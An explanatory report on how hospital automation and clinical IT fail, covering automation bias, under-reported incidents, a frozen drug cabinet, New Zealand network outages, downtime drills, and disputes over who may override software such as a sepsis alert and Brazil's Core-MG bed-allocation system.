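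Jabin found no confirmed harm to patients, but the system had failed to store the recordings that could have revealed a missed heart rhythm. Jabin also classified the incident under five safety frameworks and found no error by frontline staff under any of them. The agreement is little extra evidence, since the same researcher applied all five to the same short narrative, but the conclusion seems right. The person who tried the restart followed the instructions, which did not cover a frozen screen. Bainbridge had also noticed that written procedures can't cover every fault, so organisations train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to improvise.

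### Lost practice and misplaced trust

Bainbridge expected operators' physical skills to deteriorate without use and their knowledge to become harder to recall when they seldom needed it. She worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

Hospitals may face the same generational change. A nurse who trained with paper drug charts can probably go back to them in an outage, though more slowly than before, but a colleague who has only used the electronic record would have to learn how to run a paper drug round during the outage. This worry is plausible. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure how well staff work without the system before it is installed, repeat the test over several years and compare the results with those from a hospital that did not install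 it. Without that second hospital, they could mistake a change in patients or staffing for a loss of skill.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was unrealistic. On a ward, a simulator is safer, because practising on paper with real patients could cause the errors that the electronic record prevents. She also pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they give people the least practice. A hospital whose electronic record fails once in five years therefore has more reason to rehearse than one whose record fails every month, though it will probably find the cost harder to justify.

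Automation bias has more evidence behind it, but average results can hide it. In an invented example, a radiologist reads 1,000 scans with and without software that is correct on 950 of them.

| | Correct when the software is right (950 scans) | Correct when the software is wrong (50 scans) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Radiologist with software | 945 | 20 | 965 |

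The software is well worth having because it prevents 65 errors overall. But the radiologist needs to override it only on the 50 scans it misreads, and she now catches just 20 of those mistakes. Without the software, she would have read 40 of those scans correctly.

Most published results resemble the right-hand column. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 121 reported favourable outcomes on measures that included accuracy and users' acceptance. Only 57 measured trust directly, mostly by asking clinicians about it, and six of those checked whether clinicians trusted the AI as much as it deserved. Ten of the 57 described problems such as over-reliance, with clinicians sometimes accepting wrong recommendations. Clinicians can also trust the AI too little. In some studies, their trust collapsed after they saw it make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected.

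One experiment in the review is closer to what a hospital needs to know. Researchers deliberately gave clinicians a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations and counted how often they accepted the correct ones and rejected the incorrect ones. Clinicians did better overall when the software also gave an explanation.

Most of these studies concern diagnosis, where the clinician still makes the decision. They don't test what people do when software has already isolated a monitor or switched to a standby. Automation bias could well be stronger in those cases, because accepting the action requires no effort and undoing it means phoning someone, but that is a guess.

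### Why incident reports miss these events

A hospital that counted only its incident reports could easily conclude that automation surprises hardly ever happen. Before a report exists, somebody has to notice the event, recognise it as a safety problem and then take the time to file it. Multiplying these together gives the number of reports:

*reports* = *N* × *n* × *s* × *f*

Here *N* is the number of events, *n* is the share that staff notice, *s* is the share of noticed events that they regard as a safety problem, and *f* is the share of those that they report. If 1,000 events occur in a year, and *n* is 40%, *s* is 25% and *f* is 30%, the hospital receives 30 reports. A campaign that doubled *f* would raise that to 60, leaving 940 events unreported.

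Silent actions are the worst case because *n* is so low. *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible* (Jabin, 2026), an opinion article by the same researcher without incident counts, explains why *s* and *f* are low too. Reporting systems are set up for definite events with visible harm, while many IT problems are vague, keep recurring and have no immediate consequence. Clinicians also work around them. If a nurse learns to phone the laboratory whenever a result is late, patients get their results and nobody reports the faulty connection.

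Some reports go to the wrong place. The technician at Spokane who exposed the unknown queue did so with a help-desk ticket, the form staff used to ask for technical help. In a separate inspection at that hospital, VA OIG (2022) found potential patient safety concerns in tickets about medication and care coordination. A hospital that wanted a better count could start by having a clinician read its IT tickets.

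VA knew about 149 cases of harm because its clinicians had a list of the orders that had not reached their intended destination and used it to check what had happened to each patient. The heart unit had no such list. Outages can also directly reduce reporting, as at Guy's and St Thomas', where staff filed fewer incident reports while the systems were down.

For the same reason, the small number of published cases doesn't mean that these failures are rare. The two cases here show how such failures unfold, but not how many hospitals have a similar problem they haven't found.

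### Would more messages help?

The obvious remedy is for systems to announce what they do. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), Norman attributed the trouble to inappropriate feedback and interaction rather than too much automation. Bainbridge had already written that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

In the side-room case, the security software could put a message on the central screen as it isolated the monitor: "Disconnected by hospital security at 02:10. Bedside monitor still working." The nurse would save the four minutes she took to notice the gap and most of the five she took to work out that the fault was in the network. Reversing the isolation would still take about 21 minutes, too long for a patient who can safely wait ten. The message would help most with the override she can carry out herself, going to the bedside, because she could be there in two minutes instead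 of six.

A system can also show its state all the time. The heart unit's central screen could have displayed the time of the last stored reading, which would have stuck at around 11 a.m. during the first gap. A permanent display interrupts nobody, but it helps only if somebody looks at it, and Bainbridge's point about vigilance suggests that nobody will after a few quiet months. Jabin therefore recommends both a visible indicator and an automatic alert that reaches the ward and the IT department at the same time. The alert must not depend on the server it is checking, so it is safer for the central screen to raise the alarm when it stops receiving the server's signal.

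The main objection to adding status alerts is that intensive care units already have too many alarms, and clinicians dismiss many of the alerts they see. Jabin warns that extra alerts could make staff less responsive, and Bainbridge wrote that too many flashing red lights confuse people. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) uses "irony" for a solution that makes a problem worse, and extends the idea from automation to training, procedures and design. A status alert would be an irony in this sense if nurses learned to silence it without reading it.

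The seriousness of this objection depends on when the alert sounds. Suppose a central station loses its server for a few seconds 20 times a day and for several hours once a month. An alert for every lost connection would sound about 600 times a month for one real failure, and staff would soon ignore it. If the software waited 60 seconds before sounding, the brief interruptions would produce no alerts, and staff would learn of the real failure a minute late. That delay is small for a unit that took five hours to notice. The alert should also sound different from a patient alarm, as Jabin advises, so that a nurse doesn't run to a bed when the problem is in the server.

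Some surprises can be prevented without giving doctors another message to read. Cerner prevented many mistakes by removing the unmatched locations from the drop-down list. The later warning appeared only when somebody was about to make the mistake, and only to the one person who could fix it immediately. Both measures avoided needless alerts, but neither was enough on its own, as the 522 orders in June 2022 showed.

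Giving a reason for an action is the least certain of these remedies. Among the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 53 included explanations or displays of uncertainty. These made the AI's output easier to interpret and improved accuracy in 38 studies, but in 22, some kinds of explanation added to clinicians' mental workload or led them to rely on the AI too much. Some studies found both benefits and drawbacks. A message that software isolated a monitor "with high confidence" might discourage a nurse from questioning a false alarm.

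A nurse probably couldn't judge whether the alarm was right. Bainbridge pointed out that a person can't check a computer's decision in real time if the computer is faster and takes more into account. The most useful explanation for the nurse would cover what the software has disconnected, what still works, and which number to call.

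## How quickly can a person step in?

Staff near the patient can often work around a failed system within minutes, but repairing it may take from half an hour to more than a day. In one emergency department, a drug cabinet froze shortly before a patient needed emergency drugs to help her breathe. She had all of them 24 minutes after staff found the fault, and the cabinet worked again 15 minutes after that. A lot of time can also pass before anyone starts working on the problem. The cabinet had been frozen for 26 minutes before staff noticed, and an email to New Zealand hospital staff about an outage in January 2026 mentioned confusion over who was on call.

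### The frozen cabinet

Wears and Cook's *Automation, Interaction, Complexity, and Failure* describes a large urban hospital with 40 automated dispensing cabinets, linked through the general hospital network to two central computers. (Wears, Cook and Perry (2006) published the case in an engineering journal under the same title.) All the hospital's drugs came from these cabinets, except for a few resuscitation drugs kept in carts. An interlock blocked the release of a drug unless the main information system held a current, pharmacist-approved order. The emergency department did not use the interlock because its staff often couldn't wait for an approved order.

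The interlock depended on the main information system, so when that system failed during an upgrade, pharmacy staff sensibly switched the interlock off to let nurses on the wards get drugs. After the system was working again, they switched the interlock back on, the day before the incident. The system then crashed again, and they started to switch the interlock off a second time.

To change the setting, the central computer had to exchange messages with every cabinet about every drug it stocked. With a hypothetical 250 drugs per cabinet, that would be 10,000 exchanges. This time the procedure set off a flood of messages, and the cabinets could not respond to anyone at the keyboard while processing them. Most eventually seemed to recover, but the one in the emergency department's resuscitation area did not. Nobody found out what caused the flood or why that cabinet stayed frozen.

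When pharmacy staff overrode the automatic interlock, they also disabled a cabinet in the emergency department. They had assumed the procedure could not affect that department because its cabinets did not use the interlock, but those cabinets shared a network with the ones that did.

The table gives times in minutes after the patient entered the resuscitation area. The people involved estimated many of these times afterwards, so any time could be wrong by a few minutes.

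| Minutes | What happened |
|---|---|
| −60 | The patient arrives and gets a routine bed; the main information system crashes |
| −30 | Doctors give their first orders; pharmacy staff start switching off the interlock |
| −20 | The patient's breathing gradually worsens; the cabinet in the resuscitation area stops working |
| 0 | The patient enters resuscitation in severe respiratory distress |
| +3 | Doctors order emergency drugs aloud |
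| +6 | A nurse finds the cabinet frozen |
| +8 | A clerk alerts the pharmacy; other nurses try nearby cabinets and search likely places |
| +12 | Doctors open the resuscitation cart and prepare to insert a breathing tube |
| +13 | A pharmacist arrives |
| +15 | Nurses find albuterol, which opens the airways, in another treatment area and give it |
| +17 | Runners are carrying drugs from the main pharmacy |
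| +30 | The patient has received all her drugs and her breathing starts to improve |
| +45 | The cabinet works again after a restart |

The patient went to intensive care after two hours and needed a breathing tube two hours after that. She went home on the eighth day with no lasting harm.

### Where the time went

The cabinet had been frozen for 26 minutes when the nurse found it. She or he then took about two minutes to give up on it and have the clerk call the pharmacy. The pharmacist arrived five minutes later and took about four minutes to examine the cabinet and organise the runners, who needed another 13 minutes to bring everything. They finished 50 minutes after the cabinet froze and 24 minutes after the nurse found it. The cabinet was working again 39 minutes after the nurse found it.

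The patient herself waited 27 minutes, because nobody ordered the emergency drugs until +3. Noticing the fault earlier would have shortened her wait, but by less than 26 minutes. If a nurse had found the cabinet as soon as it froze and the response had taken just as long, the runners would have been ready by −9. They would still have had to wait for the order at +3, and would have finished at about +16 instead of +30.

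The pharmacy staff monitoring the system had seen cabinets drop off-line earlier, at about −20, but at first they blamed the network. They thought the emergency department was unaffected, so they saw no reason to warn it. A one-minute phone call at that point would have saved the patient about 14 minutes.

The nurse's own response was quick, even though the screen told him only "Printer not available". He did not try to work out what was wrong. He asked the clerk to call the pharmacy and another nurse to try the other cabinets, while the doctors turned to the resuscitation cart. When people try several routes at once, their times don't add up, and the patient gets the benefit of whichever finishes first:

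*time until help arrives = time to notice + the shortest of the routes tried*

The cart was open six minutes after the nurse discovered the problem, the albuterol arrived after nine minutes, the runners had delivered everything after 24, and the cabinet was working after 39. If the staff had waited for the repair, the patient would have gone without any of her emergency drugs for 42 minutes after the doctors ordered them.

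When the Merge Hemo application crashed, staff could restart it in the room in about five minutes. Repair took longer at the dispensing cabinet, where a member of the pharmacy's computer staff arrived 20 minutes into the incident and the restart came 25 minutes after that.

The case doesn't show how long the patient could safely have waited. She survived the delay, but by +12 the doctors were preparing to insert a breathing tube, so they evidently doubted she could wait for the drugs. She later needed the tube anyway, and the account doesn't show whether giving the drugs earlier would have prevented that.

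### Why the pharmacist did not open the cabinet

The cabinet had a bypass for reaching its drugs during downtime, but the pharmacist decided not to use it. The drawers and the bins inside them weren't labeled with drug names. Only the cabinet's computer could show where each drug was, and it was frozen. The individual packages presumably had labels, but someone would have had to open drawer after drawer and read them while the patient struggled to breathe, with a real chance of picking the wrong drug.

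This seems to have been a good decision, largely because the main pharmacy was only one floor below. On a ward far from the pharmacy, or at night with no runners, searching the drawers might have been faster. A printed contents list next to the cabinet would have made the bypass usable, if someone replaced the list whenever the stock moved.

### Did the incident show that the hospital was safe?

Parts of the organisation thought so, because nurses and pharmacists had overcome the problem and the patient came to no harm. They were partly right, because a hospital that recovers from failures is safer than one that doesn't. But a single good outcome is very weak evidence. Even if failures like this one seriously harmed one patient in three, two in three would still end without serious harm.

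Luck also played a part, because nurses found some of the drugs on top of another cabinet, not yet returned to stock. The hospital had bought the cabinets partly to stop drugs from being left out like that.

Wears and Cook trace the problem to the planning. The hospital made no formal risk assessment. The planners knew that a cabinet could break down, but they reasoned that most drugs are not urgent and that the resuscitation cart would cover the rest. The cart was stocked for cardiac arrest, and the planners had not thought of patients who were still some way from arrest but needed drugs within minutes. Nurses and emergency doctors had raised safety objections, but they were not on the planning team, and the organisation treated them as obstructive. The hospital was in severe financial difficulty, and the savings attracted its leaders.

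After the incident, nurses stopped trusting the cabinets and began to hoard drugs. A private stock would make the next failure less dangerous, but it would undermine the inventory control that the cabinets were supposed to provide. It would have been better to add drugs that can prevent an arrest to the resuscitation carts, where everyone could find them and somebody would check the expiry dates.

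### How long can a patient wait?

Some functions allow far less time than the emergency drugs did. Brain damage can begin about four minutes after the brain's oxygen supply stops, so a patient whose ventilator fails needs someone to take over the breathing almost at once. Patients with dangerously low blood pressure often depend on a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, wears off within a minute or two of the infusion stopping.

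| Function lost | When harm can begin | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing support | Within minutes | A hand-squeezed breathing bag at the bedside |
| Vasopressor infusion | Within a minute or two | A spare pump and a prepared syringe |
| Heart monitoring | At once if the heart stops, otherwise not at all | A nurse at the bedside or a portable monitor |
| Laboratory results | Minutes to weeks, depending on the test | A bedside analyser or a phone call to the laboratory |

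These are rough figures, and a very sick patient may have less time. Most ventilators and pumps keep running when the network fails, so an outage usually cuts off orders and remote alarms but not the treatment itself. If the device itself stops, calling a help desk is too slow, and only someone already in the room with a replacement at hand can act in time.

Monitoring is different because losing it harms a patient only if something goes wrong while nobody is watching. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of cardiac arrest on a given day. The chance that the arrest falls in a particular ten-minute gap is about 1 in 14,400. If it does, the patient's chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth with every minute without treatment. The ten-minute limit in the side-room case was therefore a judgement about acceptable risk. A hospital might reasonably accept a ten-minute gap for one patient but not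 a 12-hour outage for 100 such patients, because it should expect about one arrest for every two such outages.

Laboratory results vary the most in how soon they are needed. A doctor treating a dangerous heart rhythm may need a potassium result within minutes, while a routine cholesterol test can wait weeks. A hospital that has lost its laboratory system needs a way to mark the few urgent samples, or they will wait in the same queue as the others.

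A person can step in only after noticing that something is wrong. In a German simulation, 20 intensive care nurses each looked after three patients, played by actors, while researchers fed false readings to the monitors. Only about 60% of the nurses recognised that something was wrong with the equipment (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training*). The study was small and simulated an attack, but it suggests that plausible false readings are harder to notice than a blank screen.

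### Health New Zealand's outages

Health New Zealand (Health NZ), which runs the country's public hospitals, had four significant network outages in January 2026. Reports by the public broadcaster RNZ and a later account by the agency show how long it can take to learn of a failure and reach someone who can fix it.

The first outage began at 3.21 a.m. on 13 January and affected hospitals in the south. In RNZ's *Public Service Association says southern hospitals experienced major IT outage* (2026), a senior employee said that his first email about it came at 7.35 a.m., more than four hours later. Night staff may well have heard sooner by other means. Health NZ initially said that the outage had lasted just over 12 hours, but the employee and his colleagues were still having trouble the next day. In an official reply to an information request, Health NZ (2026) said that systems were fully restored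 at 3.31 p.m. on 14 January, 36 hours after the outage began. A ward that planned its staffing around the first announcement would have returned to normal too early.

Two days after the first outage began, systems failed at hospitals in and around Wellington. According to RNZ's *Health NZ confirms another major tech outage* (2026), an email to all staff listed "a gap in knowledge around who is on-call" as an outstanding issue. A clinician claimed Health NZ did not know which provider was managing some local systems over the summer break. Staff could use critical systems again at around 9 a.m. and all systems by about 4 p.m.

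Neither source reports how long it takes to find the right person. If, for example, three teams were equally likely to be responsible and each wrong call took 10 minutes, staff would lose 10 minutes on average, and 20 at worst, before anyone began to look at the fault. An up-to-date wall list of who is responsible for each system would save that time at almost no cost.

In an internal memo from late January, quoted in RNZ's *Doctors, nurses at South Island hospitals plagued by IT issues* (2026), Health NZ told staff it had listened to their feedback that support channels could be confusing and that "response times have been lengthy". It was working to cut the service desk's response time from three minutes to under two, set up a single phone number and publish a guide to getting help.

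The single number will probably help more than the faster response. One minute is a small part of an outage that lasts hours, but a clinician who doesn't know whom to call may lose much more time. Help can also be slow after someone answers the phone. The employee who spoke to RNZ about the first outage said that staff who rang for help now had to log a ticket and wait, and that a colleague had waited a week for someone to fix a user profile.

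In another failure, on 16 February, some doctors in the south could not see recently completed notes, although the record system was otherwise available. Health NZ identified the problem at 11.32 a.m. but did not issue its critical priority notice until 12.30 p.m. For almost an hour, doctors who had not heard about the fault could have assumed a patient's record was complete.

The public service union blames the outages on cuts to IT staff, which the agency denies. RNZ reported that about a third of IT roles had gone in 2025. Health NZ's own figures suggest a much smaller drop, from 1,412 people before the cuts to about 1,300 filled posts in March 2026. The two sets of figures may not count the same things, and neither shows whether the people who left were the ones who knew how to fix a particular hospital's systems at night.

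Health NZ said after each January outage that care had continued safely. That may be true, but in April it wrote that it had no formal assessment of the effect on patients and no evaluation of how its contingency plans had performed. It was still finalising an internal report, and it withheld its incident reviews because they described weaknesses in its systems.

Another outage followed on 22 July, when a network connection failed at Waikato Hospital and the standby equipment did not work either. Staff used pen and paper for more than 11 hours while technicians restored the service by hand, McBeth (2026) reported in *Waikato IT outage leaves hospital staff using pen and paper*. The agency has since asked suppliers how it could monitor its critical systems better. Its current tools do not consistently give it a single view of those systems, so it may not spot failures as early as it could,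 the agency told suppliers, according to McBeth's *Health NZ lacks clear view of critical digital systems, RFI reveals*. The request covers around 867 applications, many of them run separately in different districts.

### Working on paper

Downtime procedures work fastest when staff expect the downtime. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with more than 1,900 inpatients that shut down its information system for about 90 minutes at 2 a.m. for an upgrade. Staff had prepared a separate emergency prescribing program and used it for 22 orders, including drugs, laboratory tests and other examinations. An order took 18 minutes and 40 seconds on average from issue to completion, including about eight minutes for nurses to confirm it and another seven for the receiving department to verify it. Even on a quiet night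 with advance warning, an emergency order could take longer than some patients can wait, mostly because people had to notice it and respond.

An unplanned switch to paper also brings mistakes. When a record system failed without warning in critical care at King's College Hospital in London, staff moved all prescribing and drug administration to paper. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019), in *A review of prescribing & administration errors*, compared the paper charts of 47 patients with the electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy. Pharmacists had checked some of the charts, but not consistently. Electronic prescribing also produces errors, so without a count from an ordinary day, it is impossible to tell how many of the 26 the outage caused.

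Surgery also takes longer during downtime. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review of research on health records, cites a comparison in which patients exposed to downtime spent 1.10 times as long in the operating room and 1.04 times as long in hospital afterwards. That would add about 12 minutes to a two-hour operation and five hours to a five-day stay. These averages suggest a modest effect on most patients, but they could hide a few long delays.

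Working on paper also takes extra staff. During the northern outage on 28 January, Health NZ told staff to use whiteboards and paper forms and to expect laboratory results by phone, followed by paper copies through the pneumatic tubes. It also asked them to be "super careful" when labelling blood tubes by hand, according to the memo quoted in RNZ's *Massive 12-hour IT outage at North Island hospitals* (2026). Newstalk ZB's *Auckland and Northland hospitals hit by major IT outage* reported that nurses did clerical work instead of looking after patients because too few administrative staff were on site.

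When too few people are available to do the work by hand, the delay grows as the outage goes on. If a laboratory receives 60 requests an hour but can process only 20 by hand, it falls 40 behind every hour. A sample that arrives after three hours has 120 others ahead of it and waits six hours. A bypass that was quick enough at the start may therefore be far too slow a few hours later. Early in the outage, the hospital has to add staff, put urgent samples first, or stop ordering tests that can wait.

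Staff do not always follow written procedures. In the three-week pathology failure that Scantlebury and colleagues studied, staff had formal guidance but relied mostly on informal workarounds. Some of these may have been better than the guidance, but a workaround that only one ward knows is hard for the laboratory or a nurse borrowed from elsewhere to follow.

### What do drills improve?

ONC recommends at least one unannounced downtime drill a year, partly because many organisations are likely to have staff who have never worked with paper records. Several of its other recommendations would shorten specific steps in the time budget. It suggests alerting staff to a failure through a call tree on mobile phones, which doesn't depend on the hospital network. To help staff decide what to do, the written policy should name who is in charge on both the clinical and the technical side, and each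 unit should keep a paper copy. To help them carry out the plan, staff should have a small reference card and the login details for the read-only record. ONC bases its guides on published research and expert consensus, but it doesn't estimate how many minutes any of these measures saves.

It also recommends an in-depth review of unexpected outages that last more than 24 hours. The dispensing cabinet's 65-minute outage falls below that threshold, as do all but the first of Health NZ's four outages in January. A hospital that relied on that threshold alone would miss a short failure that nearly killed someone, so it should also review any failure that delayed urgent treatment.

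In May 2022, after eight months of preparation, the university hospital in Ulm, Germany, held a large exercise that simulated a three-day IT outage in three hours (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023, *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken*, "Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals"). The data centre, radiology, pharmacy and clinical chemistry departments practised working without IT, while the hospital's emergency management team responded to simulated messages from other units.

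The share of units with a plan for an IT failure rose from 1.7% before the preparation to 86.7% afterwards, although the counts in the paper's table add up to 54 of 60 units, or 90%. Participants rated the exercise's usefulness at 85% but their own and the hospital's preparedness at only 34%. Both scores were converted from school grades, and 34% is roughly a 4.3 on a scale from 1 (best) to 6. Pfenninger and colleagues estimate that departments would manage only a quarter to a third of their normal work. The most resilient unit was the blood bank, which still worked mostly on paper.

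They conclude that the preparation did more for the hospital than the exercise. This is plausible, since staff used those eight months to write the plans, buy stand-alone computers and arrange for people to carry documents between departments. The approaching exercise probably gave them a reason to finish. The simulation could not show how fast the plans worked, though, because it compressed 24 hours into each hour. The rise from 1.7% to 86.7% counts plans regardless of their quality.

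In a drill that Bae and colleagues ran at a hospital in South Korea on 3 July 2024, 60 staff sat at computers in one room and guided seven simulated outpatients through a virtual copy of the hospital, from registration to payment. Staff completed all seven scenarios, in 25 to 47 minutes each, and five facilitators judged the system 80% ready for use. The session took 70 minutes less than the previous year's conventional drill.

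The exercise revealed technical faults, including problems with user permissions and with how the program classified prescriptions. But the hospital normally sees about 3,500 outpatients a day, so 60 people for seven patients is a very generous ratio. The scenario also left the network and internal messaging working, though either could fail in a real outage. None of the patients was in intensive care. Bae and colleagues did not test whether participants later handled an outage better than people who hadn't taken part.

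They cite a systematic review which found that full-scale disaster exercises improve how staff respond. The review covers disasters in general, though, and the improvement may not carry over to an unresponsive drug cabinet. The two IT exercises show that drills prompt hospitals to write plans and also reveal gaps in those plans. Neither exercise shows that patients get their drugs sooner or that fewer come to harm.

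A better test would measure response times at the bedside. A hospital could run unannounced drills on randomly chosen wards, then simulate the same failure on all its wards six months later. Observers would record when staff noticed, whom they called and when the simulated patient received the right drug. About twenty wards might be enough to detect a large difference in response time, but would be far too few to detect a difference in deaths.

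Some steps are much easier to test. A manager can ring the on-call number at 3 a.m. without warning and time how long it takes to reach someone who knows the system and is allowed to change it.

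## Who has the authority to intervene?

The person who sees an autonomous action hurting a patient usually has to rely on someone elsewhere to undo it. For example, when security software disconnects a monitor, the nurse can go to the bedside, but only the security team can restore the connection. The main rules in the US, the EU and England mostly require organisations to plan for failures, record hazards or appoint an overseer. They don't settle what the nurse may do in this situation.

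### Seven people who might act

A failure at night could involve up to seven people. Their powers differ between hospitals, so the table shows a typical division of work.

| Person | What they know | What they can do | What they may usually decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside clinician | The patient's condition | Use another device, switch to paper, restart a machine in the room | Care within their licence, and whether to work around a system |
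| Pharmacist | The drugs ordered and their safe substitutes | Approve orders, send drugs by hand, sometimes switch off an interlock | Whether to release a drug |
| Clinical engineer | How medical devices work, and which ones run without a network | Test, replace or reconfigure a device | Whether a device is fit for use |
| Hospital IT | Servers, accounts and network connections | Restore a server, start a failover, reconnect a device | The order of repairs |
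| Security operations centre | Alerts and signs of an attack | Isolate or release a machine | Whether a threat justifies isolation |
| Incident commander | Second-hand reports from every department | Very little directly | Priorities for the whole hospital, including closing services |
| Vendor | The product's design and known faults | Withdraw or correct an update, repair remotely if the machine is online | Default settings, and which changes the customer can make |

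In the frozen-cabinet case, pharmacy staff were able and allowed to switch off the interlock, but they didn't know that a patient in the emergency department was about to need drugs. The nurse knew this but could not open the cabinet. Once a pharmacist walked over, one person could see how urgent the case was, judge the risk of searching unlabelled drawers and send for drugs from the pharmacy.

Clinical engineers, who maintain the medical devices, are easy to leave out of a security decision. In the side-room case, an engineer could tell the analyst which connection carries the readings to the central station, so that the analyst could restore it and leave the rest blocked. But a hospital may have an engineer on site only during the day.

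An incident commander, the manager who runs the hospital's response to an emergency, can settle a dispute between a ward and the security team. But hospitals appoint one for large events, and are unlikely to declare an emergency over one disconnected monitor. In a small incident, the nurse and the analyst may therefore have no common superior they can reach in time.

Vendors make many of their decisions before anything goes wrong. In July 2024, for example, managers at CrowdStrike's customers could not hold back its new detection rules.

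Giving the nurse more authority helps only if it removes a slow step. In the side-room case, reaching the analyst and waiting for a decision took twenty of the thirty minutes needed to reverse the isolation. If the nurse could release the monitor herself, reversal would take ten minutes, which is at the patient's limit and still slower than walking to the room. If the central screen also showed her what had happened, she could release the monitor in about two minutes.

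The danger is that the nurse can't tell whether the security alert is true. A safer button would restore only the connection to the central station and notify the analyst at the same time, so that the nurse wouldn't have to make decisions about malware, or the analyst about a heart patient.

### A sepsis alert in Nevada

Disputes about authority can also arise when software only gives advice. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a case involving Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A few years earlier, an elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse, who was directing the nurses' work, followed the protocol and told Hart to start intravenous fluids.

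Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were not working properly. He warned that her body might not clear the extra fluid, which could build up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted, citing the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The alert changed no other system and blocked nobody, so it was not an autonomous action. Its force came from a protocol and from a supervisor who applied it. Hart had the authority to refuse but not to order another treatment. If the doctor had not been within earshot, Hart's refusal might have left a woman with very low blood pressure untreated until he found someone who could prescribe. A nurse who may refuse an order therefore needs a quick way to reach a prescriber.

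This is Hart's account of a single case. The hospital declined to discuss it but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. The article doesn't report whether the woman had sepsis or what happened to her later. Doctors sometimes give fluids to dialysis patients with sepsis, so the charge nurse's instruction was not absurd. The stronger criticism is that she stood by it after Hart pointed out the catheter.

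Hospital policy can also limit what staff may do about an alert they distrust. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Policy still required bedside staff to assess each one, which took nurses away from patients they already knew were at high risk. Kaiser said that decisions remain with care teams. The two accounts are compatible if nurses can disagree with an alert but must still assess it.

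### A bed queue in Minas Gerais

In Nevada, the person with the authority to change the treatment was close enough to overhear the argument. In the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, the doctors who decide which patient gets a hospital bed work in the capital, Belo Horizonte, while the patient may be in a small town hours away.

On 19 May 2026 Minas Gerais replaced its bed-allocation system, SUSFácil, with Core-MG. According to *Governo de Minas avança na modernização digital da regulação de leitos*, from the state news agency Agência Minas, hospital staff fill in required fields about the patient, which the software uses to produce indicators of clinical priority. The state then looks for a suitable bed using a map that it updates three times a day. If the updates are evenly spaced, the map can be up to eight hours old.

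Two weeks after the launch, Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, a 32-year-old psychologist, sought care for gallstones. *Brazilian Woman Dies After AI-Powered Hospital Failed To Remotely Transfer Her*, a post on the blog thewinepress, translates a local news report into English. The blog's commentary is hostile to AI in general, but the translated report includes both the family's account and the state's reply. Molina lost feeling in her arms and legs on 2 June and worsened until doctors had to put her on a ventilator. Her family went to court to speed up the search for an intensive care bed. One became available on 6 June in Oliveira, about 300 km away. She travelled there by private plane and died a few hours later.

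Molina's twin sister, Sâmela Cardoso Tenente Furtado, a lawyer, said that Molina's condition deserved a 10 but the system accepted only 6.8, so patients with scores of 6.9 or 8 could go ahead of her. Furtado said that the system would not accept a higher severity because of the test results it kept receiving, and that doctors had "lost the autonomy" to say how ill a patient was.

The state health department, SES-MG, replied that the hospital's request had gone into the system immediately. It said there were no beds in the nearby city of Juiz de Fora, so the search had widened to other regions and private hospitals. It also said the criteria for care had not changed and that doctors still evaluated every case.

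The family and the state could both be right about who was in control. Agência Minas' *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma* describes a two-stage process in which the software classifies a request first and a regulating doctor, who controls access to beds, then reassesses it. The doctor treating Molina may have been unable to raise her score, while a doctor in Belo Horizonte could have. Nobody has published a record of whether a regulating doctor looked at the 6.8 score or tried to change it.

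Treating doctors did not necessarily have the final say before Core-MG either. In a rule on emergency care, SES-MG (2023) had already made public managers, working through regulating centres, responsible for prioritising access. SES-MG's *Resolução SES/MG Nº 10.825* (2025), which opened recruitment for on-call regulating doctors, gives them the title "Autoridade Sanitária", or health authority. The new software may have changed how much a treating doctor's opinion counted in practice, but it did not create the division of authority.

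It is also unclear how much time the regulating doctors have. The state said more than 200 doctors were analysing cases, and its recruitment notice set a 24-hour working week. At those hours, 200 doctors would provide about 690 hours a day between them. By mid-June the system was receiving about 4,500 requests a day, which leaves roughly nine minutes for each. That could be enough for a straightforward case, but that time also has to cover phone calls and patients who get worse while they wait.

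There is no proof that the score caused Molina's death. It could have delayed her transfer only if a suitable bed went to somebody less ill, and no published evidence shows that this happened. Zanella (2026) reported in *PJF move ação civil pública contra nova central estadual de regulação*, published in the newspaper Tribuna de Minas, that she had needed a neurological intensive care bed, which would have limited the number of suitable beds. Even an earlier transfer might not have saved her. The translated report said that the cause of death was still under investigation, while Tiền Phong's *Brazil*, a Vietnamese news report, said the death certificate listed septic shock as the cause.

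Reports also differ on the legal case. IBTimes UK's *Brazilian Woman Dies After AI Flags Her as Too Low a Priority* says the family is suing over her death, but the translated local report mentions only the request for a bed made while she was alive. Most of these questions could be answered from a log of her scores, each doctor's changes and the beds free at the time.

At a hearing in the state legislature on 1 July, a regulating doctor, Airton Carlos da Silva, said that his colleagues had not helped design Core-MG and had received too little training. He also said that some patients had gone to hospitals not equipped to treat them. The state's deputy health secretary acknowledged that staff without a degree had at times done work related to regulation, but said this was not the current model, according to *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026). If such staff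 reviewed requests, that would weaken the state's assurance that doctors evaluated every case.

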